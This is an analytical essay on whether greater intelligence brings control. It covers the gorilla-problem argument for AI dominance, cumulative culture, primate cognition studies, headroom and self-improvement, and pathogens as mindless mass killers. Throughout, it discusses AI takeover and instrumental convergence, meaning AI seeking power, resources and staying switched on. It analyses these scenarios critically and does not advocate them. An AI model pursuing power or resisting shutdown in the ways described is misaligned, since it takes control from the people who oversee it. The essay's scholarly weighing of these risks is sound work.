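# Does greater intelligence confer decisive control over outcomes?

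## What intelligence, power, control and harm mean in this debate

Many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that when any two parties want different things, the more intelligent one ends up in control. The assumption matters most for superintelligence, a system whose cognitive ability far exceeds that of the best humans in nearly every field. If the assumption is true, the aims of such a system would determine the future of the people who build it. If it is true only under certain conditions, the danger depends on whether those conditions are met.

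Critics of the assumption that greater intelligence confers control point to things that have no mind. A virus can kill millions of people without planning anything, and scientists who understand it down to its genetic sequence may still fail to stop it. Critics also cite weather, ecosystems, other microbes, and markets, which nobody directs. How much these examples weaken the assumption depends on its exact meaning, and people in the debate use its main terms in several senses.

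*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the chains of reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, includes a typical version of the argument. In this version, AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. The study counted six such chains, from four speakers. The argument moves from intelligence to power, so its strength depends on whether the middle step is an empirical finding or just follows from the definition of "intelligence".

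### Two meanings of intelligence

One common meaning of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for features that recur in definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. In the features they identified, intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, relates to success at some goal, and depends on adapting to different goals and surroundings. They condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition remains a standard one, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reviews it among the main candidates.

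The other meaning is cognitive ability, or skill at learning, reasoning, predicting and designing, measured apart from what it achieves in the world. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition, "skill-acquisition efficiency", fits this meaning. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay of September 2026, contrasts it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working definition, roughly the capacity to find means to an end, and argues that people who compare humans with machines rarely say which of the two they are ranking.

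The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, shows why the definition of intelligence matters. When someone asked him what intelligence is, he said it was the ability to achieve goals. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. People who worry about superintelligence almost always picture an extraordinary scientist or engineer rather than a more extreme Stalin, but then credit it with the power that came from the definition.

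If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, "intelligence brings power" is true by definition, so it cannot support a forecast. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay, explicitly argues from such a definition. It traces "intelligence" to Latin words for choosing between, defines it as whatever lets a party choose what happens despite opposition, and concludes, with no further steps, that building something more intelligent than all humans is the same thing as giving up control. The conclusion follows from the definition, but engineers who had built a system better at science than every scientist would not know whether it was intelligent in this sense until they saw whether it won against opposition.

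The same essay also makes a different kind of argument, based on competitive games. The author roughly estimates that in the video game Dota 2, every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player rated near 14,000, the top of the scale, would then have odds of about 6,561 to 1 of winning an otherwise even match at the 2,000 level. This claim is empirical and could turn out false, so it can provide some evidence. It is unclear how much, because a game gives both sides comparable starting positions. Patel warns that games such as Go and Diplomacy isolate and reward strategic reasoning, and so train people to expect the same of politics.

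Legg and Hutter have a partial defence against the Stalin example. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* defines intelligence as an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, rather than as the ability to deal with one fixed and known environment. Stalin succeeded in one environment, the Soviet state, which gives little reason to think he would have excelled in a physics laboratory. Read strictly, then, the definition does not make him highly intelligent on the strength of his career. But it also does not guarantee that an intelligent agent will have control, because an agent can score very well on average and still lose in the actual environment, where its opponents already hold the money and the armies.

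An older definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy, which Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) also lists, comes closer to separating intelligence from power. McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". On this view, the other parts would include muscle, money and official position.

If intelligence means cognitive ability, whether it brings power becomes an empirical question, and we can at least describe how to measure intelligence without considering forms of power such as wealth, office or a following. Luuk (2026) gives a procedure in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Two systems receive the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each produces a ranked list of hypotheses for a set of tasks in some field. A fixed testing protocol accepts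 or rejects each hypothesis. A system's score is the weighted share of its hypotheses that are accepted, where higher-ranked hypotheses count at least as much as lower-ranked ones. The system with the higher expected score is the more intelligent in that field.

Patel reads the cognitive sense narrowly, as something like manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. This makes the gap between intelligence and power look wider than it need be, because predicting how a committee will vote, or which argument will win over a hostile audience, is also cognitive work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in reply to Patel that one AI could in principle combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's feel for people. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but he doubts whether training systems on tasks such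 as coding will produce them. From here on, "intelligence" without qualification means cognitive ability in the broad sense, including social prediction.

Whether cognitive ability is a single quantity remains in doubt. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) dismissed most scenarios of AI catastrophe as preposterous. One of his objections is that such scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to machines. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes and answers this objection in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker holds that any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others.

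Alexander replies that mental skills rise and fall together in humans, other animals and AI systems. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variance in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also borrows a joke from a 2017 paper on the impossibility of "super-sized" machines, that it is unclear whether a tall thin person or a short fat one is "bigger", yet a cruise ship is bigger than either. That seems right for large gaps, which are what the argument about superintelligence concerns. His reply does not, however, address the word "power" in Pinker's complaint. A common factor in test scores makes it reasonable to call one system more intelligent than another, but the claim that greater intelligence brings control needs a separate argument.

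### Power, agents and control

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, whether it comes from wealth, office, allies, weapons, knowledge or any other source. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) sketch the "effective power" of an AI system as a function of its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, the resources it can reach, the authority people have delegated to it, its coordination with other actors, and the institutions and controls around it. They deliberately leave the form of the function open. Cognitive ability might outweigh the other inputs once it is high enough, or it might count for little when one of them is near zero. Patel leans towards the second view and gives the most weight to authority and trust.

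One attempt to connect intelligence and power treats intelligence as the ability to gain power one does not yet have. The discussion around *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, distinguishes "keyholder power", which comes with a position, from skill at acquiring more power than the position was meant to give. One commenter objects that power mostly grows out of power already held, as money does, but suspects that a sufficiently large advantage in intelligence could still produce sudden jumps in power.

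An agent can have power in this sense. An agent is a system that models the world and chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a person or, within its small world, a chess program. A storm or a virus is a non-intelligent force, a cause that has effects without goals or plans. Evolution and markets are distributed processes, patterns that many interacting parts produce although none of them directs the whole. The parts may themselves be agents, like the traders in a wheat market, who all have plans although usually none of them decides the price.

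Something has causal influence on an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. It controls the outcome only if the outcome also depends on its aims, so that a different aim would have led to a different result. Non-intelligent forces often have a great deal of causal influence. A hurricane that flattens a town influences the town's history as much as any mayor, but it doesn't control that history because it has no aims.

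People in this debate often conflate control of a process with control of an outcome. Controlling a process means steering it, for example by moving a storm off its track. Controlling an outcome means securing the result one cares about, which may not require steering anything. A town that cannot move a storm still has a good deal of control over how many of its people die, because it can evacuate before the storm arrives. Controlling a process also does not guarantee the outcome. A central bank can set its interest rate exactly where it wants and still miss its inflation target. When someone points out that no intelligence, however great, could steer a hurricane, the natural reply is to ask which outcome was at stake and whether there was another way to secure it.

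Luuk uses "control" in another sense, for the set of actions that an agent has both the permission and the means to carry out. In this report, that is access, one of several sources of power. His definition is useful to engineers deciding what an AI system may do, but a system can have wide access and still fail to achieve its goal.

### Harm

"Harm" covers an equally wide range. A pandemic that kills millions is a large-scale harm, but humanity has recovered from such pandemics. The literature on AI risk often concerns harms that are permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints. The first is human extinction. In the second, irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization. In the third, permanent disempowerment, humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic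 means of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous.

A virus might in principle cause extinction or collapse. Disempowerment is a different kind of harm when it happens because another agent has taken over the decisions, since the loss is that someone or something else has control, and no one need die. Evidence about how many people a pathogen can kill therefore bears much more directly on extinction and collapse than on this form of disempowerment.

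### Four claims

With these terms in place, the assumption that the more intelligent party ends up in control turns out to be several claims, which stand or fall separately:

- NECESSITY: large-scale harm requires intelligence.
- SUFFICIENCY: enough intelligence secures control.
- INCREASE: more intelligence gives more control, other things equal.
- DECISIVENESS: a large lead in intelligence outweighs every other advantage.

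The virus is a counterexample to NECESSITY, but the argument that AI is dangerous does not depend on NECESSITY. Intelligence can be dangerous even if things without it can also cause harm. The scientists' failure to stop a virus they understood bears on SUFFICIENCY. It shows that human intelligence, with the tools and institutions of the time, was not enough, but it does not show whether a much greater intelligence would have been.

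Taken literally, SUFFICIENCY is too strong. Luuk observes that an agent that can neither act on the world nor communicate has a negligible effect on it, however intelligent and knowledgeable it is. Defenders of SUFFICIENCY can instead claim that an agent with some channel to the outside, perhaps only a conversation with one person, will find a way to get the rest of the access it needs if it is intelligent enough. Most of the serious disagreement is about this revised claim and how intelligent the agent would have to be.

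INCREASE is the most modest of the claims about control, and it applies only when other things are equal. A brilliant poor person who loses to a dull billionaire is therefore not a counterexample. A test of the claim would compare parties who have similar money, allies and information but differ in cognitive ability. INCREASE could hold everywhere and DECISIVENESS could still be false, just as extra money helps a candidate in most elections even though the richest candidate often loses.

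DECISIVENESS is the claim that with a big enough gap in intelligence, other advantages stop mattering. This claim underlies talk of a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and settle what happens. Because it compares one party with its rivals, it can be true even if SUFFICIENCY is false. For example, a party might defeat every opponent on Earth and still be unable to prevent an earthquake. An example from nature may therefore count heavily against SUFFICIENCY without weakening DECISIVENESS, and evidence that clever people often lose to powerful ones may do the reverse.

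### Being able to dominate and wanting to

All four claims concern ability. Whether an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone is a separate dispute. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that it would not. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not set them. They say humans associate intelligence with dominance because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain social rank, whereas AI systems did not go through natural selection and have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

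The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence. Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as obtaining resources or staying switched on, so a system might seek power without valuing it for its own sake. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* calls this the strongest argument for the risk, but adds that it assumes the system is goal-directed. Separate evidence is needed to show whether any actual AI model keeps the same goal as its circumstances change.

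Even if Zador and LeCun are right about motives, that doesn't settle what a machine would be able to do. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they imagine a worst case in which armies of superintelligent robots fight a world war under human command. An ambitious person could still use a system that has no ambitions of its own, and how much that person could then control depends on SUFFICIENCY, INCREASE and DECISIVENESS.

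## The argument from human dominance over other species

The main evidence that intelligence brings control is human dominance over other animals. A human is slower than a leopard and weaker than a gorilla, yet humans decide which forests stay standing, and so largely decide whether leopards and gorillas survive. Many writers on AI infer from this that a machine far more intelligent than humans would have the kind of power over humans that humans now have over gorillas.

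### The case for dominance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a version of the argument in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He describes the animal world of five million years ago as an arms race. Predators had teeth and claws, their prey evolved shells, horns and venom, and no species won because each new weapon met a new defence. Humans, whom he calls the "Squishy Things", then appeared with no armour, claws or venom. An observer at the time would have had sensible reasons to think them harmless. Their fingers could not cut stone, they had no steel to cut it with, their bodies could not produce the heat to melt metal, and their fingers were far too big to manipulate DNA. Humans later did all these things indirectly, using one tool to make the next. Yudkowsky thinks that people who expect an AI to be harmless until someone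 builds it a robot body are making the same mistake as the observer.

He also answers the objection that guns and money are more powerful than intelligence. He counts both as products of intelligence because people invented them, and he counts charisma too because it comes from the brain. This is a fair point about humans as a species, but it is less helpful for a conflict between two people when only one has a gun, because that person need not be the one who could have invented it.

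Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, since other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he argues that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. He adds that humans have one advantage, which is that they move first by choosing how to build the machine. He is cautious about how much power such a machine would have, writing that it "could become very powerful".

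The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. As the Taipei Times (2024) retells it, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance, about 10 million years ago, to the line that led to humans. The two species still share almost 98 percent of their genes, but humans now control the world gorillas live in.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) reduces the argument to three steps: humans have power over the world and its other species because of their intelligence; they are going to build machines more intelligent than themselves; and they will then have to keep control, permanently, of machines much more powerful than they are. Russell defines both power and intelligence in terms of achieving one's objectives, so the argument supports a forecast only if "intelligence" is taken to mean cognitive ability.

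In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell said that nobody had offered a plausible story of how a less intelligent species could control more intelligent machines forever. This puts the burden of proof on optimists, and it is reasonable to ask them for a plan. But failing to see how humans would keep control is weak evidence that they would lose it. Yudkowsky's observer could not see how soft creatures would ever cut stone, and that was no evidence that they couldn't.

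Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the argument furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that building superhuman AI would by default lead to a loss of control severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. The book starts from the human case, with a first chapter titled "Humanity's Special Power" (*Resources for Chapter 1*), and its sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies three explicit premises in the book, the first being that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. A Lawfare review replies that the book does not settle whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

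These versions differ in tone and confidence, but they share a structure:

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. The cause is their greater intelligence.
3. The relation continues above the human level, so that a still more intelligent party would have still more power.
4. AI will go far above the human level.

The argument's conclusion is that AI will dominate humans, or at least will be able to. This is a form of DECISIVENESS because it implies that nothing humans have besides intelligence can make up for the gap in intelligence.

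### Which species humans dominate

Humans dominate the large land animals, and Russell uses chimpanzees to show that humans need not be better at everything to do this. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he answers the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell points out that chimpanzees still survive only because humans allow it.

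Human dominance is less clear over insects and microbes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, notes that species of every level of intelligence exist side by side. She writes that elephants "have not in any sense won over gnats", and that they do not rule gnats or have obviously greater control over the environment.

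Humans have tried for centuries to get rid of mosquitoes, cockroaches and rats, with local success at best, so their lack of control over these animals can't be put down to a lack of trying, as it might be for elephants and gnats. The first premise therefore holds for animals that are large and breed slowly, but it is doubtful for those that are small, numerous and quick to replace their losses. Humans are also large and breed slowly, so restricting the premise in this way gives them little reassurance.

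Another weakness of the argument is that it rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that humans are smarter than chimpanzees and utterly dominant over them, but it also considers other species of unequal intelligence. Lions and leopards quite often kill the chimpanzees that live alongside them, whereas chimpanzees should control these cats, or at least be safe from them, if the smarter animal generally won. Chimpanzees also do not reshape their surroundings to suit themselves. The post is by a self-described non-expert who knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem or wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it.

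Chimpanzees and leopards are only one pair of species, and leopards are not stupid. But the dominance argument depends on a trend across species, and so far it has one striking data point, humans. The author pictures a graph of animals' control over their surroundings against their intelligence as a nearly flat line with a jump at humans. That would mean crossing some threshold matters far more than being a little smarter on either side of it. Among readers who replied, one suggested the threshold was the ability to make weapons better than any animal's natural ones, another suggested shelter and food storage, and several suggested the ability to pass knowledge down the generations.

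The second half of the argument depends on there being another jump above humans. The post leaves that open, and its author sees no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that there is one. A single past jump shows that jumps can happen, but it is little evidence of how many there are.

### Intelligence or culture

The leading candidate for the threshold is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations, beyond what any one person could invent. If culture explains human dominance, the premise that intelligence is the cause needs revising.

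Grace illustrates this by imagining Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the oceans, furniture, electronics and almost any fact he looks up. Bob's comforts did take intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and everyone who lived between her and him. Bob also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messages, whereas Alice might at most attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace adds that even within a modern society, geniuses live much like everyone else. She concludes that without a society, human-level intelligence achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

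The writer David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he says, apparently through cultural evolution and without any increase in innate intelligence. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of the much larger increase in power that began with the industrial revolution.

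Chapman overstates the first part. Another reader in the same discussion points out that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other ways of preparing food that they had to learn from one another. Humans had also settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed. Chimpanzees did nothing comparable. Chapman's remark about the industrial revolution is harder to answer. Human brains hardly changed between 1700 and 1900, while the energy, metal and firepower at human disposal grew enormously. Since individual intelligence stayed about the same, it cannot explain that growth.

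In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected what amount to natural experiments, which a reader of the LessWrong post summarises. European explorers without supplies in unfamiliar country tended to die unless they could learn from the local hunter-gatherers. The explorers had ordinary human brains and lacked only the local knowledge. Henrich also describes isolated peoples who lost complex technologies such as boats after their numbers fell below a certain level. In both cases, people of normal intelligence had much less power once they had less access to other people's knowledge.

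These cases show that intelligence without culture gives little power, but they don't show where culture comes from. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) bears on that question. It uses a controlled comparison of young children and other apes to test two explanations of human ability. The first is that humans simply have more general intelligence, meaning better memory, faster learning and longer planning. If so, young children should outdo apes by a similar margin on tasks of every kind. The second is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, and acquire most of their other abilities through those skills. If so, there should be an age at which children handle objects no better than apes do but are already far ahead in dealing with others.

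The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to read or go to school. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with people. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or picking a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as solving a puzzle after watching someone else do it, following a person's gaze, or working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

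On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 percent of the time, and orangutans about 59 percent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 percent and the apes between 33 and 36 percent. The absolute figures mean little, because guessing would succeed half the time on some tasks and never on others, but the contrast between the two domains is large. Chimpanzees did better than the children at combining quantities and at using a stick to fetch a reward. These results fit the second explanation much better than the first.

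Other primatologists objected to the social half of the study. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the person demonstrating and pointing was human, so none of the apes was tested by a member of its own species. Apes do learn socially from a familiar ape or a human they have bonded with, and they pass on what they learn quite faithfully. Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, answered similar criticisms that Boesch had made earlier. They said that experiments had controlled for most such problems, and that no evidence showed captive apes to be less skilled than wild ones. Tomasello (2018) nevertheless recalls that one of his own early contrasts, in which children imitate a demonstrator's actions while chimpanzees only reproduce the outcome, needed softening after later research. The social gap is probably real but somewhat smaller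 than the scores suggest. The objection does not affect the tie on physical tasks.

Tests of other species raise a further difficulty. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like the apes. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tasks for eight hand-raised ravens. The birds had their full abilities by four months of age and performed much like adult apes on tasks involving quantities, causes and social skills, though not on every scale. Monkeys, ravens and apes may really be about equally intelligent, or the tests may be too coarse to separate them. If the tests are too coarse, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees also means less than it seems to.

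If the scores are accurate, they add to the comparison of species. Common ravens live across much of the northern hemisphere, while orangutans survive only on Borneo and Sumatra. Flight and diet presumably explain more of that difference than any ability the tasks measured.

The children's age also matters, because a two-year-old's brain is still growing. Pika and colleagues cite work by Wobber and colleagues in which children's skills developed faster than those of chimpanzees and bonobos, so a gap in general intelligence might appear later. By then, children have absorbed years of language and teaching, which makes it very hard to tell how much of an adult's ability is innate and how much comes from other people.

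### What culture changes for AI

A defender of the dominance argument can accept nearly all of this and reply that culture itself depends on cognitive ability. Learning from a demonstration and guessing what a teacher intends are cognitive abilities, and according to Herrmann and colleagues, they are where humans most surpass apes. Bostrom's version of the argument already includes culture. In a passage quoted by Thought Economics, he credits human brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances. If intelligence is defined broadly enough to include social learning, it is still the cause of human dominance, but indirectly, through culture.

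I think the reply is right as far as it goes, but 

it changes what the premise can support. For most of their history humans had the brains and not the power. They also needed a great deal of time and a large population in contact with one another. The human record therefore shows that a certain kind of intelligence makes great power possible, which is weaker than saying that power grows in step with intelligence.

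An AI system may not have to wait as humans did, because it can start from what humans have accumulated. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at extracting information from that stock and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than the simple argument suggests. Readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* give some reasons. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. A system expert in every field could also immediately apply a result from one field to another, whereas findings can otherwise take decades to spread between disciplines. Russell likewise expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills.

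One of those readers draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that chimpanzees mostly don't. Because humans already do, an AI could accumulate culture faster than humans but could never be to them what they are to chimpanzees. Another participant suggests that a difference in speed alone may still leave humans far behind. His example is a person who is awake for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. The others have only about thirty times as much waking time, but after a few such days the person would be overwhelmed by the news alone.

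Grace doubts that AI would have the access to knowledge and cooperation that people have. People learn a good deal by working beside others, and a factory embodies knowledge that even its owner may not have in writing. What people can do with knowledge also depends on whether others will employ, pay or listen to them, and humans may refuse to do so for machines. She also argues that scale matters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not outdo a whole society at building weapons either. To match a society, it would need to be as productive as one, perhaps by running in a great many copies.

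Grace describes one exception. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. The first AI to solve a ten is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it has surpassed all of humanity, because adding more mathematicians of the same ability would not have helped. The value of a small lead therefore depends on whether the work can be divided among many ordinary contributors.

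### Room above the human level

The third premise, that the relation continues above the human level, requires what Grace calls headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence playing by the rules would draw every game against that child.

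Headroom can also be small because people already get most of the value. Grace estimates that forks are about 95 percent as good as they can be, so a designer twice as clever could not make a fork twice as good. Headroom can be small in complex tasks too. Some computational problems are provably hard for any method, and in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow until they ruin the forecast, greater intelligence may improve forecasts only slightly.

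Other tasks can be done far better than humans do them. Before calculators existed, one could have guessed that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and a machine need not share that limit. Where thinking time is the bottleneck, a mind that runs twice as fast can do twice as much in the same time. Chess and Go also turned out to allow better play than the best humans': Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017.

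Contests of this open-ended kind matter most for the dominance argument. Success in a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so extra skill keeps its value for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Grace cautions that if brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, verdicts may come out much as before, and that a winner who takes a fixed prize gets no more than a human winner would have got. But to gain control, a machine would need only to beat humans, even if the prize stayed the same size.

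An independent AI's opponents would also have tools, and good software makes a person a stronger opponent. Grace points out that an AI artist far faster than a human of 2015 might have been hardly any faster than a human using the image generators of late 2022. If people keep getting the same abilities as tools, an independent AI's lead over them could stay modest. The lead might still be large where events move too fast for people to consult a tool, or where nobody can build the ability into a tool without also building an agent.

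Better reasoning also doesn't win every kind of contest. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Say that each driver loses 10 points in a crash, and that if only one swerves, he loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other must choose between losing 1 point and losing 10. The better the other driver reasons, the more surely he swerves and loses. A more intelligent driver may think of throwing away the wheel first, so the game doesn't favour stupidity as such. But it does show that victories in chess and Go, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, are a poor guide to conflicts that can ruin both sides.

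### How far AI can go

On the fourth premise, Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physical arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That is enough to reject the idea that humans are the upper limit of intelligence. Like Pinker, he rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, so "far above the human level" has to mean far above it in most activities that are relevant to power.

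How quickly AI might reach that point depends partly on how well it can improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is one half, an initial gain of 1 is followed by gains of a half, a quarter and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

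The case for a low k is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step of progress. An AI that invests work w in improving itself would then gain only about log(w). Using the natural logarithm, a million units of work would yield about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those would add less than a ten-thousandth of a unit to the gain. Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for a high k. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he infers that better brains did not become exponentially harder to reach. He calls this way of putting it incredibly oversimplified. The comparison also concerns how hard it was to evolve better brains and doesn't show how much power each improvement gave.

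A k above 1 does not determine how fast a chain reaction grows. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. If prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Grace makes a similar point about AI, noting that technology already helps to improve technology and that such a feedback loop can run slowly or fast. She also thinks the total amount of machine thinking matters. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

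## Pathogens as a cause of mass harm without a mind

Humans have the least control over organisms that are small, numerous and quick to reproduce. Pathogens, the microbes that cause disease, are the extreme case. A virus has no nervous system, and a bacterium can react to chemicals around it but cannot form a concept of a human. Both have killed as many people as the largest wars.

The Fight to Spread Life's blog post *Hunting Superintelligence* considers how a less intelligent party might defeat a far more intelligent one. It points out that viruses, bacteria and protozoa routinely kill people, and it also lists many simple predators. The larva of the *Epomis* beetle, for example, has at most about a million neurons and eats frogs that have around 15 million. The post attributes such predators' success to ambush, which leaves the victim no time to use its intelligence, but concedes that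 time otherwise favors the more intelligent party.

Pathogens don't fit this explanation, because plague kept returning to Europe for centuries and people had plenty of time to think about it. Something without a goal can do so much harm because of how it copies itself and what happens to the copies.

### Copying and spread

A virus that enters a suitable cell makes the cell produce more viruses. Some of these reach other people, for instance through coughs, dirty water or insect bites, and the process repeats. How fast an outbreak grows depends mainly on how many others each case infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, and on how long each round of infection takes.

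If each infected person infects an average of 2.5 others five days later, one case leads to 2.5 new cases on day 5, 6.25 on day 10 and about 16 on day 15. By day 50, there would be about 9,500 new cases and a total of nearly 16,000 people infected. At the same rate, there would be 91 million new cases on day 100.

Real outbreaks slow down before that, because infected people increasingly meet others who are already immune. Once 60 percent of the population is immune, only 40 percent of those 2.5 potential infections can happen, so each case infects one other person on average, and beyond that point the epidemic shrinks.

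The same arithmetic makes early action effective. If people avoid half of the contacts that would have passed on the infection, the reproduction number falls to 1.25, and the tenth generation has about 9 new cases instead of 9,500. This works even if nobody understands the virus or can cure it. But a government that delays by ten days faces more than six times as many new cases, and it has to decide while the outbreak still looks small.

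### Pandemics beside wars

The table compares three pandemics with the two world wars. All the figures are estimates, and some are very rough.

| Event | Estimated deaths | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1353, Europe only | 25–50 million | Few places kept records of deaths or population |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million, often given as 50 million | Poor records, especially in India, China and Africa |
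| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported; about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone, counting unreported deaths | Many countries do not register all deaths |
| First World War | 15–22 million | Civilian deaths from hunger and disease |
| Second World War | 60–85 million | Deaths in China and the Soviet Union |

The higher COVID-19 figure comes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which gives a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The WHO compared deaths in those two years with the number expected without a pandemic. This method also counts people who died because hospitals were full, and it misses part of the toll if lockdowns prevented other deaths, such as those from influenza or road accidents.

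The Second World War probably killed more people than any of the three pandemics, although the highest estimates for the 1918 influenza exceed the war's death toll. Relative to population, the Black Death was far deadlier. It killed perhaps 30 to 60 percent of Europeans, whereas the war killed about 3 percent of the world's population.

War and disease are also hard to separate. Troop movements helped spread the 1918 influenza, many of the civilians who died in both wars died of infections, and disease caused a large share of the deaths during the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Even so, the 1918 influenza killed at least as many people as the First World War, and probably more, although generals, engineers and industries had worked for four years to make the war deadly.

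### How resistance arises

Medicine has since become far better at treating infections, but success against bacteria sets off a process that undermines it. This process is selection, a change in a population because some variants leave more copies than others. In the case of antibiotics, it works as follows:

1. The bacteria in an infection are not identical. Copying errors change their genes, and bacteria also pick up genes from one another.
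2. An antibiotic kills most of them. A few may happen to carry a variant that protects them.
3. The survivors multiply, now with less competition, and the rare variant becomes common.
4. The resistant bacteria spread to other people and can pass the protective genes on to other bacteria, sometimes of a different species.
5. Doctors switch to another drug, and the process starts again.

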